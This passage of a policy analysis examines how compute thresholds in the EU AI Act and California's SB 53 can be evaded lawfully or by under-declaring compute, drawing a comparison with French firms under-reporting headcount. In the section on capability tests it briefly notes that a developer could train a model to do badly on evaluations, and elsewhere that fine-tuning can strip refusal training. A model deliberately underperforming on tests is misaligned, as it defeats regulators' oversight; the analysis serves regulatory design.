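The bill would require large developers to admit evaluators chosen by the state. All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The definition of such incidents would widen to include the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the bill would also lower the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 to one. State Senator Scott Wiener,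 who wrote SB 53, supports lowering the threshold that determines which companies it covers. The legislature can take up the bill in January.

If the threshold were 10^25, disputes over what to count would no longer matter much for the leading models, but they would matter for smaller ones. The hypothetical model that took either 9 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be far above the threshold either way. The 90-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example took 8.1 × 10^24 operations to train, and its private synthetic data took another 6 × 10^24. The EU counts both, which puts the model over 10^25. If AB 1 kept SB 53's sentence on counting, California might not count the synthetic data, and the same model could be under 10^25 there.

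### The case for a narrow law

When it passed SB 53, the legislature said that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that their models might become dangerous later and that new legislation might then be necessary. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits and excluding foundation models below the compute line.

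Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the result, arguing that the two tests together give the law a small and clear scope, so most companies can tell at once that it does not apply to them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related case for transparency rules over detailed prescriptions, arguing that legislators cannot rewrite prescriptions as fast as the technology changes. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) warns that regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while regulating too late may leave the public exposed. On this view, SB 53 mainly serves to gather evidence for later laws.

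These are good reasons to keep embedded evaluators out of a ten-person company, but weaker reasons to keep the line at 10^26, because a fixed line's scope changes as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation itself warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed the law would take half as many by the end of January 2027 and 10^25 in early 2030. Lowering the line to 10^25 now would therefore allow for about four and a half years of progress from the date of signing, which is a large step if the only aim is to keep up with efficiency.

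The Carnegie Endowment had already pointed out in 2025 that SB 53 did not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. McCandlish's statement is harder for defenders of the 10^26 threshold to answer, because it concerns Anthropic, a leading American developer with ample means to comply, rather than a small company that wider coverage might burden.

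A lower threshold would also cover some small companies. A developer with one training run of 2 × 10^25 operations and little other research spending would escape AB 1's heaviest duties, but it would have to assess its model for catastrophic risk and report incidents within 24 hours. The cost would depend on how detailed the assessments have to be.

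## Capability the count leaves out, and rules proposed to cover it

A developer can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. The developer can build on an existing model, train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let the finished model use more compute on each question. All of this is lawful, and the developer can truthfully declare a low figure.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed a rule for each of these techniques. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it while Executive Order 14110 was still in force and before the European Commission published its guidelines. The guidelines have since closed some of the gaps the paper identified and made one of them official policy.

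| Technique | Proposed rule | What a regulator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute | The compute for each stage |
| Expanding a model | Cut the threshold to a half, or more cautiously to a fifth | Whether the developer grew the model from a smaller one |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Regulate the new model if the model it learned from is above the threshold, or cut the threshold to a tenth | Which model it learned from, and that model's compute |
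| Extra compute in use | Convert it into training compute and add it to the total | How much compute the model uses for each request |

### Fine-tuning and expansion

Researchers have mostly found that fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has. Erben and colleagues describe one exception, a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent. The fine-tuning used about 2 per cent of the model's original training compute. The gain was in one subject, and small models still reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones.

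Post-training used a fifth of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025. Erben and colleagues judge that this post-training improved the model's reasoning by much more than that share would suggest, but they warn that this is a single example.

In expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and trains the larger model. It learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. Most of the experiments used small language models from several years ago, and the highest figure comes from an image model, so the savings for a model near 10^25 FLOP could be quite different.

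The EU and California both count fine-tuning, and the EU also counts the compute used to train any parameters that a developer reuses. Suppose a developer would need 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model from scratch, but saves 45 per cent by growing it from a smaller one. The total, including the smaller model, is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold even though the count includes every operation.

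Pistillo and Villalobos designed their 15 per cent rule for Executive Order 14110, which did not say whether fine-tuning counted. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a measurable difference. They defined a measurable difference as a 2 per cent fall in prediction error, about twice the random variation in the data they used. According to a well-known scaling law, that takes 14.4 per cent more compute, which they rounded up to 15.

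A regulator could administer this rule, since it needs only two figures that the developer already has. But it would create a second threshold that a developer could stay just below. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, and the compute threshold is 10^26. If fine-tuning adds 16 per cent, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 and the model is covered. If it adds 14 per cent, the true total is 1.03 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning doesn't count and the official figure stays at 9 × 10^25. The developer could therefore avoid coverage by lowering its reported fine-tuning figure by two percentage points. In the EU and California, where all fine-tuning counts, adopting the rule now would loosen the law.

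The proposed rule for expansion is harder to justify. It would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP if expansion saves 50 per cent of the compute, and to about 2 × 10^24 at the highest saving. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by not disclosing the smaller model it expanded, and an inspector would need the training history to detect this. There is also no obvious reason to single out expansion, since a developer that used a better training algorithm to get the same model for the same compute would keep the higher threshold.

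### When another company modifies the model

Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and company B trains it further. B becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of A's compute, or about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If B uses 3 × 10^24, it must count A's compute as well as its own, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so it has to notify the Commission. If B uses only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, still over the threshold, but B is not the provider and A isn't responsible for B's work. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still decide that B had changed the model significantly, but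 B would have little reason to raise the question.

The European Commission made the rule relative because a given amount of new data takes more compute to train on in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed figure would treat models of different sizes unequally. An earlier version of its guidelines used a fixed figure, a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. For upper-tier models, the final guidelines keep that figure only for cases where the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute.

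Modifiers have a reason to overstate the original model's training compute. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can add up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes the provider, compared with only 3.3 × 10^24 if it doesn't know. A modifier that estimates 6 × 10^25 when the true figure was 3 × 10^25 doubles its allowance. Such estimates are hard to dispute when the company that trained the original model publishes no compute figure.

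The guidelines also don't specify whether a company has to add up successive modifications. A company that modifies a model three times, using 20 per cent of the original compute each time, could count each round separately. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 per cent rule avoids this problem by adding all fine-tuning together.

Regulators could instead look at what the modification changed. The Joint Research Centre (2025) lists six studies that it commissioned to help implement the Act, including a framework for deciding from changes in behaviour whether a modified model is a new one. That would catch a small amount of training that had large effects. But someone would have to choose the tests and run them on both versions, and a modifier could understate the change by choosing tests on which the two versions score alike.

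### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which EU guidance calls the parent model. The outputs can be text or the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. A company can get those probabilities from its own model or an open one, but a rival's commercial service typically supplies mostly text.

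One experiment from early 2025 shows how little compute this can take. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini, and used them to fine-tune an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which could have executed at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. The original model had solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the fine-tuned model, s1-32B, solved 15.

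The fine-tuning took little compute partly because Alibaba had already done most of the training. It had trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of this size. The test was also small, with only thirty problems. Pistillo and Villalobos cite other experiments with very different compute savings. In one set, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, while the developers of another model reported using 50 times less.

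#### A provider that distils its own model

One passage in the EU guidelines lets a provider leave out the compute used to train the parent model. But another treats everything a provider does after a model's large pre-training run as further development of the same model, and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends.

Suppose a provider has a parent model with 300 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The parent generates two trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 300 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including those two trillion, using another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the student is a separate model, its total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. If the student is a further development of the parent, it is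 part of a model already in the upper tier, so leaving out the parent's compute gains the provider nothing.

The guidelines do not say which passage prevails. The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently expected that parent and student might sometimes be the same model. It almost certainly did not mean that a provider could then leave out the model's own pre-training, because compute that updates a model's parameters always counts. The quoted wording is probably just meant to keep providers from having to count the same training twice.

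Under the most workable reading, the count depends on whether the student inherits the parent's parameters. A student that starts from random parameters and goes through its own large pre-training run would be a new model, with a total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A student made by removing parts of the parent and retraining the rest contains the parent's parameters, so under the rule on reused parameters its count would include the full 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

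The broader reading has awkward results when the parent is below the threshold. If the parent took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the student 3 × 10^24, treating them as one model gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold, although neither reaches it alone. The provider would have to notify the Commission because it had made a smaller, cheaper version of a model that needed no notification, which seems unlikely to be what the drafters intended.

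But the narrower reading allows a way around the threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos had warned about. A company could train a teacher model above the threshold, never put it on the market, and sell only a student model below the threshold. The company would have no upper-tier duties for the student. Whether it would have any for the teacher depends on whether the Act covers models that stay inside a company, which is unsettled.

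#### A provider that distils a rival's model

The same-model rule covers only development by the original provider or on its behalf, so on either reading a company that distils a rival's model can leave out the compute the rival used to train it. The one-third rule doesn't apply to the rival's model either, because training another model on its answers doesn't change its parameters.

If the student began as someone else's open model, the one-third rule applies to that model. In the 2025 experiment, a third of the open model's training compute was about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 47,000 times the most that fine-tuning could have used. So the rule would not have made the researchers providers, even though fine-tuning almost doubled the number of problems the model solved.

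As with bought data, the distiller has to count the compute that generated its private training data, but it usually doesn't know how many parameters the rival's model uses for each token. Generating two trillion tokens would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and 2 × 10^24 FLOP if it uses 500 billion. A student model whose own training took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be under the threshold on the first assumption and over it on the second.

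AI companies' terms of service often forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. A developer that broke such a term would have a second motive for leaving the data out of its declaration, since an accurate count would document the breach.

Under the broader reading, the company that paid to train the parent has upper-tier duties for the student, while a rival that distils the same parent into an identical student does not. This is another reason to prefer the narrower reading, under which both companies have the same duties. In California, SB 53's sentence on counting doesn't mention parent models or generated data, so it isn't clear that either company would have to count anything beyond the student's own training.

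#### Would the proposed rules work?

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. The simpler one treats a student model as above the threshold if its teacher is. For a provider that distils its own model, this would settle the conflict in the guidelines and stop the provider from avoiding the threshold by using an unreleased teacher, provided that the regulator knew the teacher existed. A provider that distils a rival's model would need to know whether that model was above the threshold. The Commission could solve this by publishing the list of upper-tier models that the Act already requires.

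It is hard to decide how much training on another model's output should make a model its student. Developers now train many models partly on machine-written text, and text collected from the web includes some written by unknown models. A law could set a minimum share, such as 5 per cent of the training tokens. A developer could then avoid the rule by reporting 4 per cent, and even with the whole dataset, an inspector might be unable to tell which text came from which model.

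The alternative is to cut the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Pistillo and Villalobos base the factor of ten mainly on student models that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but a model ten times smaller doesn't necessarily take ten times less compute. Their own evidence ranges from a factor of 2.5 to 50. The lower threshold would also cover much smaller companies. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000, scaling down from Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the wider coverage manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model that large by the end of 2024, but that number has surely grown.

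### More compute when the model is used

Running a finished model is called inference. Without changing the model's parameters, a developer or user can use more compute at inference by letting the model reason longer, generating many answers and choosing the best, or having several copies work on parts of a problem.

Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B reason for longer. When the model was about to stop, their program prevented it and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. The model then solved 17 of 30 competition problems, up from 15. That difference could easily be chance, but larger experiments had similar results. In one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, generating ten times as many answers improved a mathematics score about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. On a programming test, a thousandfold increase in inference compute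 improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute did.

For most tasks, the benefit levels off after inference compute has grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. That much extra inference reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. The benefit continues further in mathematics and programming, perhaps because a computer can often check which answer is right. *Beyond Training* gives a similar figure as an illustration, not a measurement. It suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough extra inference.

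EU law counts the compute a model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute it uses to answer customers. When a company later trains on its chatbot's past answers, the compute that produced those answers fits both descriptions. Read literally, the rule on private synthetic data covers that compute, even though the company used it to serve customers.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding extra inference compute to the training total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 operations for inference. If the developer raises this to 10^15, they treat the increase as worth two orders of magnitude of training compute, which brings the total to 10^26 FLOP. They call the increase three orders of magnitude when it is four, but the result may not change because, by their account, the general benefit has levelled off by then.

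The baseline is a bigger problem. The proposed rule defines inference compute per request, but its baseline of 10^11 operations is roughly what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses for a single token. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 9 × 10^13 operations, almost 1,000 times the baseline. Applied literally, the rule would add two orders of magnitude to nearly every model's training compute. A regulator would first have to decide how long a normal answer is, and the right length is very different for a translation and a mathematical proof.

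A rule that counts inference compute would also have to specify whose use counts. A developer might limit each answer to 10,000 tokens, while a customer builds a program that asks the same question 1,000 times. The developer of an open model can't control how much inference others run. A developer could also report the typical amount of inference rather than the largest amount its service allows, and call this an honest description of the product.

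Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that extra inference may be too expensive a way around the threshold, since every answer costs more. That argument is good for a service with millions of users but weaker for someone who needs only one answer, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in a particular system. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses a thousand times as much inference costs $10.

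### Governing inference directly

A law could regulate the use of models directly instead of converting inference into training compute. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, sorts 20 ways of doing this into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. The technology underlying 15 of them is already in commercial production, although Ansari cautions that this doesn't make it reliable enough for a regulator.

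The ratings are partly one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one step on the other two. The ratings also cover only services from major commercial providers, so they have little bearing on someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine.

*Beyond Training* finds that the methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, but controls in the surrounding service can survive it.

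Cloud companies could apply identity checks to inference as well as training, but this would be a much larger task. In a training run, one identifiable customer rents many chips for weeks. Inference involves huge numbers of short requests, many sent by other programs, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy in a way that recording a training run does not. A customer could also split heavy use among many accounts, each too small to attract attention. Under a law based on inference, the risk of understatement would therefore shift from a developer's one large figure to many small figures from thousands of users.

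### Tests that depend less on one model's figure

CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, criticises the AI Act's compute thresholds as one-dimensional and as a departure from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the law. The alternatives still need a dividing line. They differ in which facts decide who is covered and in who supplies those facts.

#### Lower thresholds with lighter duties

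A law can impose simple duties above a low compute threshold and more demanding ones above a higher threshold. The EU's two tiers do this to some extent. A legislator could go further and require every developer above 10^24 FLOP to file its parameter count, token count and method with the regulator. California's AB 1 would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, but it attaches substantial duties at that level.

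A filing duty would help deter false figures because developers could no longer stay silent. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and wanted to avoid the upper tier would have to report a specific lower number, along with parameter and token counts consistent with it. Later evidence could contradict any of these figures.

The main objection is that there would be too many filings. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass even 10^25 FLOP within months. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, because officials can evaluate only so many models properly and some of those above 10^25 probably pose no systemic risk. A filing takes much less work than an evaluation, but officials would still have to read the filings to catch anyone. Many would also come from small companies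 with poor records, whose honest mistakes would be hard to distinguish from deliberate misreporting.

#### Thresholds that change with the technology

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological developments make this necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

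Before changing the threshold, legislators have to decide which models it should cover. It should fall as algorithms improve if they want to cover models above a fixed level of capability, but rise as developers use more compute if they want to cover the most advanced models of the day.

The two aims now imply very different thresholds. The Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months ago. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate that Reason Foundation cites, then 3 × 10^24 FLOP now achieves what took 10^25 then. But the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, as Erben and colleagues report. If that growth had continued, a threshold that kept pace with it would now be between 2.5 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times the lower figure of 3 × 10^24. Sam McCandlish has said that some of Anthropic's leading models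 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the higher threshold would miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that tracks the leading models and aims to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced. They suggest reviewing it twice a year, or linking it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. The link would make every developer's duties depend on the compute one company reports. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the company behind it reported 10^27 instead, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and the rule would no longer cover any of the company's smaller models trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A rule designed to catch under-declaration would therefore also have to guard against exaggerated reports.

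Frequent changes to the threshold also make planning difficult. A developer might start a training run planned to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, expecting no upper-tier duties, and find that the threshold had fallen to 5 × 10^24 before release. The law could apply the threshold in force when training began, but a developer could then falsely claim an earlier start.

A falling threshold also needs a good estimate of algorithmic progress. Regulators would have to train models with and without each improvement to measure how much compute it saves, and Erben and colleagues call such experiments prohibitively expensive. The developers that know most about recent improvements keep them secret and would have a reason to describe their progress as slow.

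#### Capability tests

A law could also select models by what they can do, however their developers trained them. It would then cover capability gained through distillation, expansion and efficient algorithms. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities already works this way in principle, and the US executive order of June 2026 uses secret tests of hacking ability.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, supplemented its compute threshold with a capability test. The test covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It would have covered an efficient model without any change to the compute threshold. Legislators dropped the test, and it would have been hard to apply. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model trained with more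 than 10^26 operations, so there was no known model to compare others with.

The main objection to capability tests is that a developer can only forecast capabilities before training, so a law based on tests alone would apply late in development. Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. The s1-32B model solved 15 problems or 17 depending on how long its users made it reason, and the gap can be much larger with better tools or thousands of attempts. A developer could report a low score by testing with little inference and no tools or, as Heim and Koessler warned, by training the model to do badly on the test.

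Regulators can reduce this risk by running the tests themselves and setting the amount of inference, but they first need to know which models to test. A compute threshold or a filing duty can help identify them. According to LexisNexis, work on the EU's criteria for systemic risk was among the tasks that the Commission put aside for 2026 in an internal note.

Another proposal is to use reach, the number of people who use a model, as a measure of systemic risk. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Joint Research Centre study that sets out how to measure and report it. Reach is a reasonable sign of how widely a model's faults would spread, but a poor one of whether a few people could use the model to cause great harm. For example, a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff would score very low. A provider could also understate a model's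 reach by counting a business customer as one user, even if that customer's product served a million people.

#### Tests based on the developer's spending

If a spending test like AB 1's, with its limit of $100 million a year, alone determined which companies had duties, a company could not avoid them by keeping each model slightly below a compute threshold. Its spending on unreleased teacher models, distilled student models and failed experiments would all count toward the same total. The company could know whether it was covered before training any particular model, and regulators would not have to decide where one model ended and the next began.

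Spending, like revenue, is easier to check than compute. Tax rules can also discourage under-reporting, because a company that claims tax relief on its research has a reason to report high spending to the tax authority, which makes it awkward to report low spending to an AI regulator.

But the definition of frontier research lets developers lower their declared spending through accounting choices. Suppose a developer uses 60 million hours of chip time in a year, enough for about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $120 million. If the developer rents the chips from its parent company at $1.50 an hour, the cost falls to $90 million, below the limit, with no change in the research. It could also assign engineers to product development, or buy chips and spread their cost over several years. The law would need rules on all of these, and disputes over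 them would resemble the current disputes over which operations count.

A spending test also misses small companies that reuse expensive work done by others. The fine-tuning that produced s1-32B took about seven hours of chip time in total. That model is not an obvious threat to public safety, but a company that used the same method to distill a much more powerful one might spend far less than $100 million. Such a company could report accurate figures and stay below both the spending limit and the compute threshold, so a legislator who wanted to cover it would still need a test of what its model could do.

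## What a developer gains and risks by declaring too little

A developer that can stay below a threshold lawfully, by distilling a larger model for example, has no need to lie about its compute. One whose model is already above the threshold can accept the duties or declare a false figure. If it lies, it saves the cost of complying and avoids any delay to its release, but it risks a fine and other losses. A false declaration pays when

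saving > chance of being caught × (fine + other losses)

Dividing the saving from under-declaring by the losses if caught gives the break-even chance of being caught. If the actual chance is higher, declaring the true figure costs less on average. Being caught here means that a regulator notices the figure is wrong, proves it and imposes the penalty. The same calculation applies to a developer that withholds a required notification.

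### Why models just above the line gain most

Suppose compliance costs €10 million for any model above 10^25 FLOP. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can avoid this cost by leaving about a tenth of its compute out of its declaration. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would save the same amount but would have to leave out four fifths, which is much harder to pass off as an estimation error.

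The problem comes from imposing all the duties at once. If the cost instead rose steadily, from nothing at 10^25 FLOP to €10 million at twice that, the developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would save only €1 million by under-declaring.

According to Brookings, some critics of SB 53 call its threshold a regulatory cliff and worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that the EU threshold rewards providers for getting under it without making their models any less dangerous. These complaints are about lawful avoidance, but a developer that declares a false figure can gain the same advantage without giving up any compute.

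### Three illustrative cases

This example assumes that a false figure saves the developer 10 million euros or dollars, a round number chosen for illustration, and that the developer loses only the maximum fine if caught.

A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum EU fine of €300 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. If declaring too little saves it €10 million, it breaks even when the chance of being fined is 10/300, or about 3.3 per cent. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent is only €6 million, so the €15 million maximum applies and the break-even chance is about 67 per cent. The smaller company's maximum fine is a larger share of its turnover but deters it less, because both companies save the same amount.

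A single state fine of $1 million does not deter a developer from under-declaring, because even a developer certain to be caught comes out $9 million ahead.

| Case | Maximum fine | Break-even chance if the developer keeps the saving | Break-even chance if it has to comply later at full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, €10 billion turnover | €300 million | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| EU, €200 million turnover | €15 million | 67% | 40% |
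| One US state fine | $1 million | None | 91% |

The last column covers the case where the regulator makes the developer carry out the neglected duties. This requirement matters most where the fine is small.

Regulators rarely have to impose the maximum fine. If the Commission fined each company a tenth of that, the large company's break-even chance would rise to 33 per cent, and the smaller company would pay €1.5 million, which is less than it saved.

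State legislators have considered larger penalties. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. A $30 million fine would deter under-declaring if the chance of detection were above 33 per cent. The amended act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set penalties as a percentage of computing cost, according to the law firm ZwillGen. At 10 per cent, for instance, a $300 million training run would carry a $30 million penalty.

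### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are few and rough, and the most detailed one is far below 10 million. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the added cost at about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP (0.42 per cent of the estimated investment in the model) and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26 FLOP (0.07 per cent). The €1 million includes about €480,000 for five extra staff to evaluate the model for four months, €138,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

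The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft of the Act, which it considered the most demanding version under negotiation. It describes its calculations as back-of-the-envelope, and it was arguing for stricter rules at the time. The estimate leaves out some duties in the final Act, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft throughout its life. Good security could easily cost more than €1 million, although a developer would want to protect an expensive model anyway.

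If the saving is only €1 million, the break-even chance of detection falls to about 0.3 per cent for the company with €10 billion in turnover and 7 per cent for the one with €200 million. A $1 million state fine would cancel out a $1 million saving only if detection were certain.

Estimates for the US reporting rule proposed in 2024 show how uncertain compliance costs are. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or 333 hours per company if it covered 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups called the total far too low, and that the head of a crypto-payments company guessed each company would spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At $100 an hour, 333 hours would cost about $33,000, and the top of the guessed range is almost 25 times that.

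The payments executive had no obvious expertise in training AI models, and the industry groups stood to benefit from a high estimate. But official estimates are unreliable too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which congressional auditors found that one federal paperwork estimate was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

None of these figures includes the cost of delay, which could exceed the cost of staff. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion takes in about €27 million a day. If a new model would increase that by a tenth, a four-day delay to finish an evaluation would cost about €11 million in revenue. Neither the EU nor California makes developers wait for official approval, so the delay depends on how long the evaluations take and whether the company would have done them anyway.

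### Losses beyond a single fine

Hiding one model can involve several violations. A large developer in California might fail to publish a release report, then fail to report an incident, and do the same with the next version. At $1 million per violation, the expected fines would exceed a $10 million saving only with more than ten violations if detection were certain, or more than twenty if the chance of detection were 50%.

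A company can also lose access to the EU market. Suppose the company with a turnover of €200 million earns a quarter of it in the EU and loses those sales for six months. Adding the €25 million in lost revenue to the €15 million fine lowers the break-even chance from 67 to 25 per cent. The lost profit would be less than €25 million, since the company would save some running costs.

Investors or customers who relied on the false compute figure might sue. Others might stop trusting the company's safety claims, and regulators would probably examine its other models more closely. These losses are hard to estimate, but for a company that sells mainly to banks and governments they could easily exceed a $1 million fine.

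An employee might also reveal that the developer under-declared its compute. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing risk, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), so it may not cover an engineer who knows how many tokens the model trained on.

The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date might gain from under-declaring compute even if the company can expect to lose, and might have left by the time anyone finds out.

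### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council (a body of elected staff representatives) and a health and safety committee, and share profits with their workers. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies the effects of these duties using tax records from 1995 to 2007. Its main results cover roughly 200,000 manufacturing firms.

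The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but the French records had a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 per cent had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47. Garicano and colleagues compared this pattern with the smooth curve they would expect without the duties, and estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust freely. They also estimated that crossing the threshold costs a firm only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, so even a small jump in cost can change behaviour.

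On this account, the firms lawfully stayed below the threshold by employing fewer people. Garicano and colleagues doubted that false reporting was a major factor, because workers are hard to hide and the authorities threatened heavy fines and prison. Firms near the threshold also invested more per worker and had their staff work longer hours, as one would expect if they were really limiting their hiring.

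Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, challenged this account. They replaced the employee numbers that firms declared in tax records with counts from social security records, which list individual workers, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Careless counting was common at every size. About half of firms declared too few workers even well below the threshold, and about 70 per cent did so near 50 employees.

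Carelessness cannot explain the pattern of these errors. Firms with anywhere from 50 to more than 70 workers were unusually likely to declare exactly 49. Askenazy and colleagues also found that the false figures helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent at a declared size of 50, but did not jump at a true size of 50.

The tax authorities had little reason to check the number of employees a firm declared because it generally did not affect the firm's taxes, and in practice firms faced no penalty for getting it wrong. The labour code used a different, more complicated count that weighted part-time staff by their hours, and employees and outside unions could not see the records needed to calculate it. A works council could appoint an auditor with access to those records, but a firm that declared 49 employees often had no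 works council. In one profit-sharing dispute, the firm's auditor counted 49.98 workers for November 2004 and the works council's auditor counted 50.31. France's highest civil court settled the dispute in 2017.

The French case therefore seems to be partly lawful avoidance and partly false declaration. The matching errors are strong evidence of false declaration, but there was probably some lawful avoidance too, since the true size of firms just below the threshold also changed a little less from year to year. AI developers are in a similar position, because they also apply a complicated counting rule to records that outsiders can't see.

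But false compute figures would be harder to find. The economists had data on many thousands of firms and could check one set of records against another. Far fewer developers train models near 10^25 FLOP, probably too few for a bulge to stand out, and no public agency records the operations in each training run. A developer can also lawfully stay below the threshold more easily than a firm can. A firm that stays at 49 employees gives up growth, while a developer can keep making its models more capable without using more training compute.

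### Volkswagen's emissions tests

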